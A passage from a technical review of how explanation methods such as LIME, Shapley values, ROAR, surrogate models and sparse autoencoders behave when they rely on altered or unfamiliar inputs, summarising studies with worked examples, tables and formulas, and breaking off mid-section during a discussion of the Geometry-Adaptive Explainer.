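LIME hides regions of an image by filling them with a colour. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different filler colours and found that the top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen regions would. They then tested a network by covering top-ranked regions with black squares, using rankings from LIME on that network, LIME on a copy trained from a different random seed, LIME on a vision transformer, and a random ranking. The network's answers changed at about the same rate for all four, so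 the test mostly measured the effect of the black squares.

The same thing happens in medical models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions, with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class with and without the alterations:

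missingness bias = D_KL( class frequencies on altered inputs ‖ class frequencies on originals )

D_KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.

Explanation methods usually alter a table by shuffling one column, so that each row gets another row's value, and then measure how much worse the model's predictions become. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives examples of the rows this can create, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), flexible models' behaviour on such rows causes significant error in the importance scores, and the direction of the error depends on the type of model and on how the columns are related.

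### Removing and retraining

When removing parts of an input lowers a model's accuracy, either those parts held useful information or the altered input is too unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these two causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

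The remove-and-retrain benchmark (ROAR) uses each attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test picture, then replaces the top-scored share with the average colour. It trains new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A better attribution method should make accuracy fall further.

They first tested the idea on synthetic data with 16 columns, only four of which carried information, using a ranking that put the columns in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless columns, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all twelve were gone. On photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. The full study needed 540 altered datasets, with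 five networks trained for each setting.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining tests a different network from the one the attributions explain. If the loan model relies on years in the job, and age carries much the same information, then a model retrained without years in the job can use age instead. Its accuracy then barely falls, so an attribution that correctly identified years in the job gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues partly allow for this by removing larger and larger shares of the input, since accuracy must fall once every copy of the information is gone.

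Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different fault. Blurring the heat maps before ranking the pixels improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add any information about the network. The shape of the removed area seems to explain this. When they removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy, but when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. Neither removal used any information about the network. A method that produces smooth, compact maps therefore gets a better ROAR score than one that produces speckled maps, even if the speckled maps are more faithful.

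### What people expect an explanation to report

Hase and colleagues think that Hooker and colleagues reached a sound conclusion by a weak argument. A network trained on the altered pictures might have coped with them, but it would be a different network. The existing network's output is still a fact about that network, however odd the input, and Hase and colleagues see "no ambiguity" about why its confidence fell: someone replaced part of the input.

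Hase and colleagues argue that someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how the model came, through training, to treat that word as evidence. But an importance score is the difference between two outputs, one of which is for an altered input. If nothing like that input occurred in training, the data did little to determine the output. It depends instead on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and settings that the designer chose for other reasons. The importance score therefore partly reflects these factors, which the reader does not expect. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

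In their mask example, suppose the model gives "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The word's importance is 0.95 minus the model's output for the mask symbol, which never appeared in training. If that output happens to be 0.90 after one training run and 0.10 after another, the importance of "dreadful" is 0.05 in the first copy and 0.85 in the second, even though the two copies may agree on every real word.

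The weakest premise in Hase and colleagues' argument is about what people expect of explanations. They have in mind a typical person who has heard the standard description of these explanations, and they accept that different groups will read them differently. An engineer about to release one particular copy of a model may want to know exactly what that copy does, including behavior that arose by chance in training. The random seed also affects outputs on familiar inputs, as they point out, so the difference between familiar and altered inputs is one of degree. Their argument is stronger for people who want to know what a model learned than for people who want to know what it computes.

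### Two models that agree on all real data

Shapley values raise the same issue, as a small example can show. Suppose two columns, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occurring half the time. Model g returns x₁. Model f also returns x₁, but adds 10 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. That combination never occurs in real data, so f and g give the same output on every real input.

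The Shapley values for the input (1, 1) depend on how the method fills in the unknown columns when it computes v(S). There are two common ways:

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X′), with the other columns X′ drawn from the data regardless of x_S

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over data in which the columns in S have the values x_S

Marginal values are also called interventional or off-manifold, and conditional values observational or on-manifold. Here is what each definition gives:

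| Known columns | g, marginal | f, marginal | g or f, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 6 comes from the impossible input (1, 0). When only x₁ = 1 is fixed, the method draws x₂ from the data, and half the time it draws a 0. Model f returns 11 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), which average to 6.

With marginal values, revealing x₁ first raises f's output by 5.5, and then revealing x₂ lowers it by 5. If x₂ is revealed first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives 3 for x₁ and −2.5 for x₂. The same calculation for g gives 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. So two models that behave identically on all real data get different explanations, (3, −2.5) for f and (0.5, 0) for g.

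Conditional values never use the impossible input, and they give both models the same explanation, (0.25, 0.25). But they assign 0.25 to x₂ even in a model that never uses it.

Sridhar and colleagues warn that people can also make explanations built on altered inputs misleading on purpose.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use model g as their example and consider the credit for x₂ a plain mistake. They distinguish between the attributes of a real person or object and the numbers fed into the program. The attributes may always go together, but one number can be changed without changing the others, and it is the numbers that cause the output. To find the effect of one input, the method should set it to the chosen value and let the others vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to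 match. This is an intervention in the causal-inference sense, and it leads to marginal values. On this view, (3, −2.5) is a correct explanation of f, because f does jump at (1, 0). Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones as an easier approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal values are the right quantity.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue instead that two models that always behave the same way should get the same explanation, even if their internal formulas differ. They also doubt that marginal Shapley values reliably describe the formula, because training does not constrain a neural network's outputs far from the training data.

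They tested this on synthetic data with 20 columns. In an ordinary row, all the values are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five values are close to 0 and the rest are close to 1, or the reverse. They trained a model that detected every outlier, then checked whether those first five columns got the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations failed this check for a quarter of outliers when the data had almost no noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

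The check assumes that a correct explanation matches how Frye and colleagues generated the data, which favours conditional values. The model's outputs are stronger evidence. When the marginal method combined values from ordinary rows, the model scored many of the combinations as outliers, so the method was partly explaining outliers that it had created.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues used ten yes-or-no answers about drug use to predict whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten. Conditional values therefore show how informative an input is about the outcome, which can differ from how much a particular model uses it.

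Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They favor marginal values for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a linear model on records from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict who would default. They then ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value and set them to the average one at a time, starting with the highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a column's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount by which the model's output falls when that column is set to its average. But the result illustrates the practical problem with conditional values, which can lead an applicant to change something the model ignores.

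Chen and colleagues support conditional values with the example of a search for genes that affect how patients respond to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a group of similar ones and none to the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit across the whole group. A biologist choosing genes for further tests doesn't much care which member of a group the model used. Marginal values did better when the model was an Elastic Net, which itself spreads weight across similar genes.

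Both purposes can arise with the same loan model. The model gives age a weight of zero, but older applicants have usually spent longer in their jobs, so conditional values would give age some of the credit. This would mislead an applicant about how the model calculates its output, but it would help a regulator who suspects that years in the job act as a proxy for age. The two kinds of value agree when the columns are independent, so the choice between them matters more when the columns are more closely related.

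Researchers still disagree about whether marginal or conditional Shapley values are standard practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, compute marginal values by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for debugging and conditional values for measuring how well a column predicts under the observed data.

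Conditional values are also harder to compute. A bank may have no applicants on file with exactly these debts and this many years in the job, so it has to estimate their average score with another model, which introduces more errors. The extra realism may not help the people who read the explanations, either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit with human analysts, found that conditional values made the analysts significantly more confident but no more accurate.

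### More realistic replacements

Conditional Shapley values are one way to fill the gap with something realistic. For text, this usually means asking a language model to suggest words. Hase and colleagues compared this with four simpler methods by removing random words and measuring how often the classifier was still correct. The simpler methods were replacing the word with the mask symbol, setting its internal vector to zero, deleting it and closing the gap, and leaving it in place but blocking the network's attention to it.

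Blocking attention and using the mask symbol worked best. Zero vectors were up to 10 points worse than the mask symbol. Generated words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method and took over ten times as long, although they were meant to be the most realistic.

The test put generated words at a disadvantage in two ways. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random removals for the other replacements, but had only enough compute for one removal with generated words. A fluent replacement can also change what a sentence means. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", the classifier may be right to change its answer, and the lower accuracy doesn't show that the sentence was unfamiliar.

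Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object to generated images because they are slow to produce and may not belong to the training distribution even when they look natural to a person. They keep the crude alterations but reduce their influence. They estimate how well each altered picture fits the training distribution, on a scale where the original scores 1 and a completely grey picture scores 0. They multiply the model's output by this estimate, so that a confident answer about a picture that fits poorly counts for little. This avoids choosing a cut-off between pictures that fit and pictures that don't, but the estimate comes from another trained network, which can be wrong too.

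A vision transformer can process an image with patches missing, so nothing has to fill the gaps. Jain and colleagues removed the patches they wanted to hide. The transformer generally kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing, and when its answer did change, it was usually to a related class. LIME explanations of the transformer also passed the removal test that had failed on ResNet-50. Hiding the regions highlighted by the transformer's own explanation changed its answers fastest, while hiding random regions had little effect.

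A built-in way to handle missing data doesn't always help. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, a program for tabular data that accepts blank entries, and found that leaving entries blank could cause worse bias than filling them with the average.

Replacing words with a mask symbol can also create out-of-distribution inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses this method and treats the resulting inputs as free of out-of-distribution effects. By Hase and colleagues' argument, this holds only for a model trained with the symbol, such as the masked-text model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Even then, the symbol may not be neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added 50 masks to the input of models trained with the symbol and found that their answers were more sensitive to the masks than to the real words.

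### Staying close to the input

Another remedy is to make only small changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, object that Integrated Gradients and similar methods collect most of their gradients from inputs that the model would never meet. They allow each part of the input to move only within a small range:

|x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ xᵢ / s

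Here x̃ is an altered input, x is the original and s sets the size of the region. Zhu and colleagues report that insertion scores improved by 38.21% on average and deletion scores by 11.52%. But those tests blank out large parts of the picture, so the altered pictures are far outside the region where Zhu and colleagues consider attributions meaningful.

They also define an altered input as out of distribution if it changes the model's decision, which isn't the usual meaning of the term. The loan applicant is still approved with an income of 900 thousand, so that input is in distribution under this definition. An applicant with large debts and a modest income would be refused and is therefore out of distribution, even if the bank sees similar applicants every day.

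Small changes also miss effects that the gradient misses. In the version of the loan model where income stops counting above 50 thousand, income contributes 0.20 to the score of an applicant who earns 60 thousand. If s is 10, the method tries incomes between 54 and 66 thousand. The score doesn't change in that range, so income gets no credit. Small changes keep the altered inputs familiar, but they rule out a comparison with a much poorer applicant, which may be the comparison the reader cares about.

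### Training on altered inputs

A developer can train the model on altered inputs instead of making the alterations more realistic. Hase and colleagues call this Counterfactual Training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and hides the rest. They choose the words at random because computing real explanations during training would take far too many model calls.

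Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, ranging from no loss on one dataset to a loss of about 1.5 points. Accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered any more.

Explanation methods also scored differently on the new models. These are their sufficiency scores, in percentage points, on SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Lower scores are better.

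| Explanation method | Standard model | After Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Random search tries up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Anchors looks for a few words that almost always keep the prediction the same. Anchors does better than LIME with the standard model but worse with the new one, so comparing methods on standard models can lead to choosing the wrong one.

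Most of the scores became worse, but Hase and colleagues consider them more meaningful because they now depend more on what the model learned. They don't conclude that the new models are harder to explain. A standard model's outputs on fragments are so erratic that a search through hundreds of them will find some set of words that happens to push its confidence close to 0 or 1. Hase and colleagues can't rule out that the random seed still affects the new scores.

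*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar form of training and tests what happens when every word is masked. With no words to read, a model can do no better than guess the most common class. Models with ordinary training did worse than that, while models trained on masked text matched it. The models trained on masked text needed about twice as many passes through the training data, but they performed no worse on normal text.

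Training on altered inputs changes the model and can change which columns it uses. Suppose a developer retrains model g on copies of the data with one column hidden. The new model learns to return 1 when it sees only x₂ = 1, because x₁ is always 1 in those cases. Its Shapley values for the input (1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25), the same as the conditional values. These values now describe the model correctly, because the new model uses x₂. Retraining removes the disagreement by replacing g with a model that relies on both columns, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain a decision g has already made.

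Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction that leaves the original network untouched. They take its raw class scores z for an altered input and pass them through a linear adjustment:

R(z) = Wz + b

The researchers choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the network's prediction for the original. With two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the input that the method hides, because the bias grows as more of the input is hidden.

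The correction often reduced the bias as much as retraining or more, though retraining did best on brain scans. With the correction, LIME and SHAP explanations of the scans also had better sufficiency scores. But the bias measure only compares how often the network predicts each class overall. If a network predicts "healthy" too often, shifting all its scores towards "tumour" can restore the balance without making the network better at using what each scan shows. If black squares have removed the tumour's signal inside the network, adjusting the final scores can't recover it.

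### High scores by another route

Because a standard model responds erratically to fragments, researchers can also get very high scores on an insertion test. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, wrote a program that searches for the pixel order with the best insertion score. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, its heat maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. The maps were scattered fragments that looked nothing like an object.

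To find out how the maps scored so well, they looked inside the network. For each photograph, they identified the channels (the outputs of individual filters) that supported the original prediction, by switching off one after another until the network's confidence had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off and computed

ρ = insertion score without the channels / normal insertion score

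ρ should be low if a map gets its score from the same evidence as the original prediction. ρ was 0.433 for Grad-CAM but 0.822 for the optimised maps. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score. The optimised maps therefore got most of their score through parts of the network that the original prediction did not depend on.

They also ran the optimisation on an all-black image instead of a photograph, and it still led ResNet-50 to predict the requested class for 97.1% of the targets. A high insertion score shows that the chosen pixels can produce the prediction, but the network may not have used them in that way when given the whole picture.

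Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the search that would move an activation further from its value on the original photograph. Its strictest form lowered ρ to 0.422 and the success rate on black images to 0.1%. The insertion score fell to 0.590, still slightly above Grad-CAM's.

They tested the problem with black, blurred and single-colour fillers, and note that more realistic fillers might limit it. The measure ρ is also less informative for vision transformers, where the optimised maps scored about the same as two established methods. Switching channels off can itself put the network into a state that never occurs with real pictures, which recreates the original problem inside the network.

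## Simplified stand-ins and feature dictionaries on unfamiliar data

LIME fits a new stand-in model around each input. A researcher can also fit one simple model, called a surrogate, to a whole neural network and keep it as a summary, or simplify only one part of the network. All these replacements depend on sample data, and one that matches the original on the sample can stop matching it when the data change.

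### Surrogate models

Suppose the bank's model approves anyone with at least ten years in their current job and refuses everyone else. Suppose also that every past applicant over 40 had been in their job that long and no younger applicant had. The rule "approve if over 40" then matches every past decision, although the model never uses age. If 45-year-olds who have just changed careers start to apply, the rule approves them but the model refuses them.

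Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, make this argument with two perfectly correlated columns. They also measured the effect on real records of 31,000 defendants on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. They built explanations of a five-layer neural network with data from one state, district or county, then counted how often each explanation matched the network's prediction there and in the other one.

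| Explanation | Bail: familiar | Bail: new | Students: familiar | Students: new | Patients: familiar | Patients: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

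MUSE summarises a model as a set of if-then rules. ROPE is Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method. MUSE matched the network's predictions for only 51% of students in the new district, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

For LIME and SHAP, Lakkaraju and colleagues saved a few of the local models that these methods produced and applied the nearest one to each new person, whereas LIME would ordinarily fit a new one. The drops in the LIME and SHAP figures therefore show the danger of reusing old explanations, but not that a fresh LIME explanation is worse in a new state.

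ROPE chooses a surrogate E for the model B by making this quantity small:

average over x of max_{δ ∈ Δ} loss( E(x + δ), B(x + δ) )

Δ is a set of limited changes to a few columns. For each person in the data, the method finds the change in Δ that makes the surrogate and the model disagree most, then fits the surrogate to reduce that disagreement. In the loan example, raising an applicant's age alone changes the rule's output but not the model's, so a rule about years in the job fits better.

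This means fitting the surrogate to the model's outputs on combinations that are missing from the data. Relying on such outputs was a problem for marginal Shapley values, but it is less of a problem here because the bank wants to know what the model will do if applicants with those combinations arrive.

A surrogate can be poor even if its score falls little on unfamiliar data. The single logistic regression's score did not fall in the new school district, but at 0.57 it was already close to chance.

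### Simplifying one part of a network

Other researchers keep most of the network and simplify one component until they can see what it does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on a task with known rules, training small transformers to close brackets in the right order. If a sequence opens a round bracket and then a curly one, the curly one has to close first. The training sequences used 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

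In a transformer, every position in a sequence has a vector called a query and another called a key. Each position takes information mainly from the positions whose keys best match its query, a process called attention. The trained networks had two layers: the first calculated how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second layer by collecting them from 1,000 training sequences, finding the directions in which they varied most, and keeping only the first few. When a test sequence had a pattern of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training, as few as four dimensions reproduced nearly 100% of the full network's predictions. On new patterns, the full network was still almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably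 from the full network's. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have expected failures that the full network did not have.

An eight-dimensional version also failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 levels deep, where the full network still succeeded. The main directions seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are often enough on familiar sequences. The full network also relied on finer differences between depths.

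Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that made each position take all its information from the single best-matching key, rather than reducing the vectors. It matched the full network on new patterns but erred in the opposite direction on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the full network, which closed about 75% of the brackets correctly. The full network sometimes found the right bracket but still failed because it gave too much attention to others, and the simplification removed that fault. A safety check on the simplified version would have missed some of the full network's errors.

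A similar gap appeared in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention component left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

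Fitting the simplification on more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt it would always be enough. A feature can account for very little of the variation in a network's activations and still be essential for some inputs, and any method that keeps what varies most is likely to discard such a feature. They tested only small networks and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

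### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

Feature dictionaries are a more ambitious kind of simplification. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. An encoder calculates the feature strengths z for an activation h, and a decoder turns them back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Other versions add a sparsity penalty to the training loss instead. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts both parts to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small on a large sample of activations. For GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 whose activations have 768 numbers, a typical dictionary has 24,576 features.

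A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of one of the network's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, and predicts the block's output. It therefore replaces a step of the network's calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point.

A feature dictionary can fail on new data in three ways. The encoder may not activate the right feature. The decoder's directions may no longer combine into the network's activations. A feature's label, written from familiar examples, may describe it wrongly.

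### Whether features carry over to new data

Researchers can test the encoder by building a probe from its features. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that detects some property of a text from the network's activations. If a dictionary has isolated the concepts a network uses, a probe built from a few of its features might work better on new data than one built from raw activations.

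Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared dictionary probes with ordinary logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Eight of their datasets had test examples that differed from the training examples. They changed the language in three, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used deliberately extreme versions of standard language tests for the other two. Logistic regression generally did better than the dictionary probes on these test examples.

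One failure was easy to trace to a single feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but scored 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active in English and completely inactive in French.

The feature may still be faithful, since Gemma may have a separate direction for the English phrase. In that case, the dictionary is right and only the label is too broad. But someone who trusted the label would conclude that a French text about a living room had nothing to do with living rooms.

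They also considered whether irrelevant features had caused the probes to fail. For three tasks, they had another language model rank eight features by relevance and then dropped the least relevant. This improved scores on the new data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of the tasks, much less than the scores had fallen. They concluded that the relevant features themselves caused most of the problem.

Weak comparisons can make dictionaries look better than they are. Across 60 datasets, dictionary probes that used every word of a text beat ordinary probes that used only the last word in 19.6% of cases. When Kantamneni and colleagues also allowed the ordinary probes to use every word, the figure fell to 8.7%. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the lead researchers say dictionaries repeatedly gave promising results until they were compared with a stronger method.

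In one exception, a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text did considerably better than an ordinary probe on sentences that seem to be mislabelled in a well-known grammar dataset. The probe had been trained on the dataset's labels, including the wrong ones.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information available. They searched the dictionaries of another Gemma 2 model for single features that detected this in SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and then tested those features on four other kinds of question. On SQuAD, the best features were right about 80% of the time and ordinary probes about 90%.

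Both the features and the ordinary probe had mixed results on the other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if a variable has no value. Some features also did well on questions about celebrities' ages, but the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

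The dictionary did contain good features for some of the tasks that went badly. At an earlier layer of the network, Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. This is little help to someone who has no labelled examples from the new domain, because the SQuAD results don't show which feature to choose.

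In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. The team had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals in an earlier progress update, but because of this result and parallel work, it gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment".

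That comparison measured usefulness, which differs from faithfulness. A probe can succeed by using any information in the activations, including information that the network ignores, so a dictionary could describe the network accurately and still perform worse than a probe.

### Measuring how far a dictionary is out of line

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that unfamiliar data rotate the directions a network mainly uses, while the directions in the dictionary's decoder stay fixed.

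To define this, they collect activations h from many inputs and average the matrix hhᵀ, which gives a matrix M. Its eigenvectors are directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the energies along them, meaning the average squared size of the activations in each direction. The r directions with the most energy span the active subspace. The r directions that dominate the decoder span the dictionary's own subspace. Writing Π for the projection onto a subspace, they define the faithfulness gap as

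Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where Π_new belongs to the active subspace on the new data. The gap is zero when the two subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are at right angles.

In a two-dimensional example with r = 1, suppose the activations on new data have energy 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. Keeping only the horizontal part of each activation loses an energy of 1, the smallest loss possible when keeping a single direction.

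If the dictionary's direction is 30 degrees away from the horizontal, it keeps 9 × cos²30° + 1 × sin²30° = 6.75 + 0.25 = 7 of the total of 10, so it loses 3 instead of 1. A better dictionary could avoid the extra loss of 2.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One ties the extra loss to the gap, using the energies on the new data:

(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/2 × Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)/2 × Δ²

Here d is the number of dimensions. In the example, Δ² = 2 × sin²30° = 0.5, and both limits equal (9 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 2, which is the extra loss. With more dimensions, the two limits can differ greatly. If the energies are 100, 10, 9 and 0 and r is 2, the upper limit is 100 times the lower one.

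The other bound limits how far a shift can turn the active subspace:

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ 2/(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) × ‖M_new − M_old‖

The energies here come from the familiar data. If the unfamiliar activations also had energies of 9 and 1, but along axes turned by 30 degrees, the bound would be 1.41 and the true distance 0.71. A large change in M can also leave the subspace unchanged: if the energies double to 18 and 2 along the same axes, the distance is zero.

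Both bounds concern a simplified loss. They treat the dictionary as if it could use only its r main directions, but a dictionary with 24,576 features for 768 dimensions can normally represent other directions too. Lim and colleagues therefore call this loss a surrogate for faithfulness and measure faithfulness separately, by switching features off. They use a version of comprehensiveness based on the logit, the network's raw score for its predicted word:

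comprehensiveness = (logit with all features − logit without the top 32) / |logit with all features − logit with none|

The table below shows their gaps for transcoders alongside this score, before any repair. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31. Pythia-1.4B is another small, older language model. HaluEval is a collection of prompts meant to make language models invent facts.

| | Familiar text | Newer web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
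|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: gap | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| GPT-2: comprehensiveness | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia: gap | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| Pythia: comprehensiveness | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |

The gap grew in all six shifts, but comprehensiveness fell in only one, and on Pythia comprehensiveness rose every time. These results don't support a general rule that a wider gap means a less faithful dictionary. The rises don't prove that the transcoder became more faithful either, because removal scores from different datasets are hard to compare, as the reviews showed.

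For sparse autoencoders, the gap was large even without a shift in the data. On GPT-2 it was 9.76 on familiar text and 10.95 on HaluEval, so the change of data can't account for most of it.

### Repairing the dictionary

Lim and colleagues' repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes the decoder and leaves the encoder and the network alone. It needs about 2,000 new prompts without labels, and works as follows:

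1. Run the network on the new prompts, calculate M and find the new active subspace.
2. Rotate the dictionary's main subspace onto the active one. Many rotations would do this, and GAE chooses the one that changes the feature directions least.
3. Refit the directions so that the existing feature strengths rebuild the new activations as well as possible.

The refit chooses the decoder W and the constant b by making this sum small:

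average of ‖h − Wz − b‖² + λ_geom‖(I − Π_new)W‖² + λ_pres‖W − W_rotated‖²

The λ_geom term penalizes directions that leave the active subspace, and the λ_pres term keeps directions close to the rotated dictionary. The sum can be minimized exactly, so GAE needs no gradient training.

Here are the results for the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval. The last column is the change in the network's prediction error when the transcoder's output replaces the real one, so smaller is better.

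| Dictionary | New data used | Time | Comprehensiveness | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.737 | 0.0473 |
| Fine-tuned | 5 million tokens | about 2 minutes | 0.579 | 0.0105 |
| Retrained from scratch | 100 million tokens | about 39 minutes | 0.528 | 0.2763 |
| SAEBoost | 100 million tokens | about 39 minutes | 0.921 | 0.0212 |
| GAE | about 2,000 activations | 0.5 seconds | 0.963 | 0.0014 |

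SAEBoost keeps the old dictionary and trains a second one on whatever the old one fails to reconstruct. GAE scored slightly higher than SAEBoost in a tiny fraction of the time. On Pythia, GAE took 2.9 seconds, compared with about four hours for retraining, and had the best comprehensiveness of any transcoder in all three new settings.

The half-second figure excludes the time spent searching for good settings. GAE requires choosing r, the two penalties and whether to refit at all. Lim and colleagues made these choices separately for each new dataset, partly by measuring comprehensiveness on held-out prompts. Scoring a dictionary on 1,000 prompts takes about a minute, so testing a few dozen settings this way could take as long as retraining a GPT-2 dictionary.

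Closing the gap was also a poor goal by itself. Lim and colleagues tested each part of the repair separately on HaluEval with GPT-2, with r = 32 and a largest possible gap of 8.

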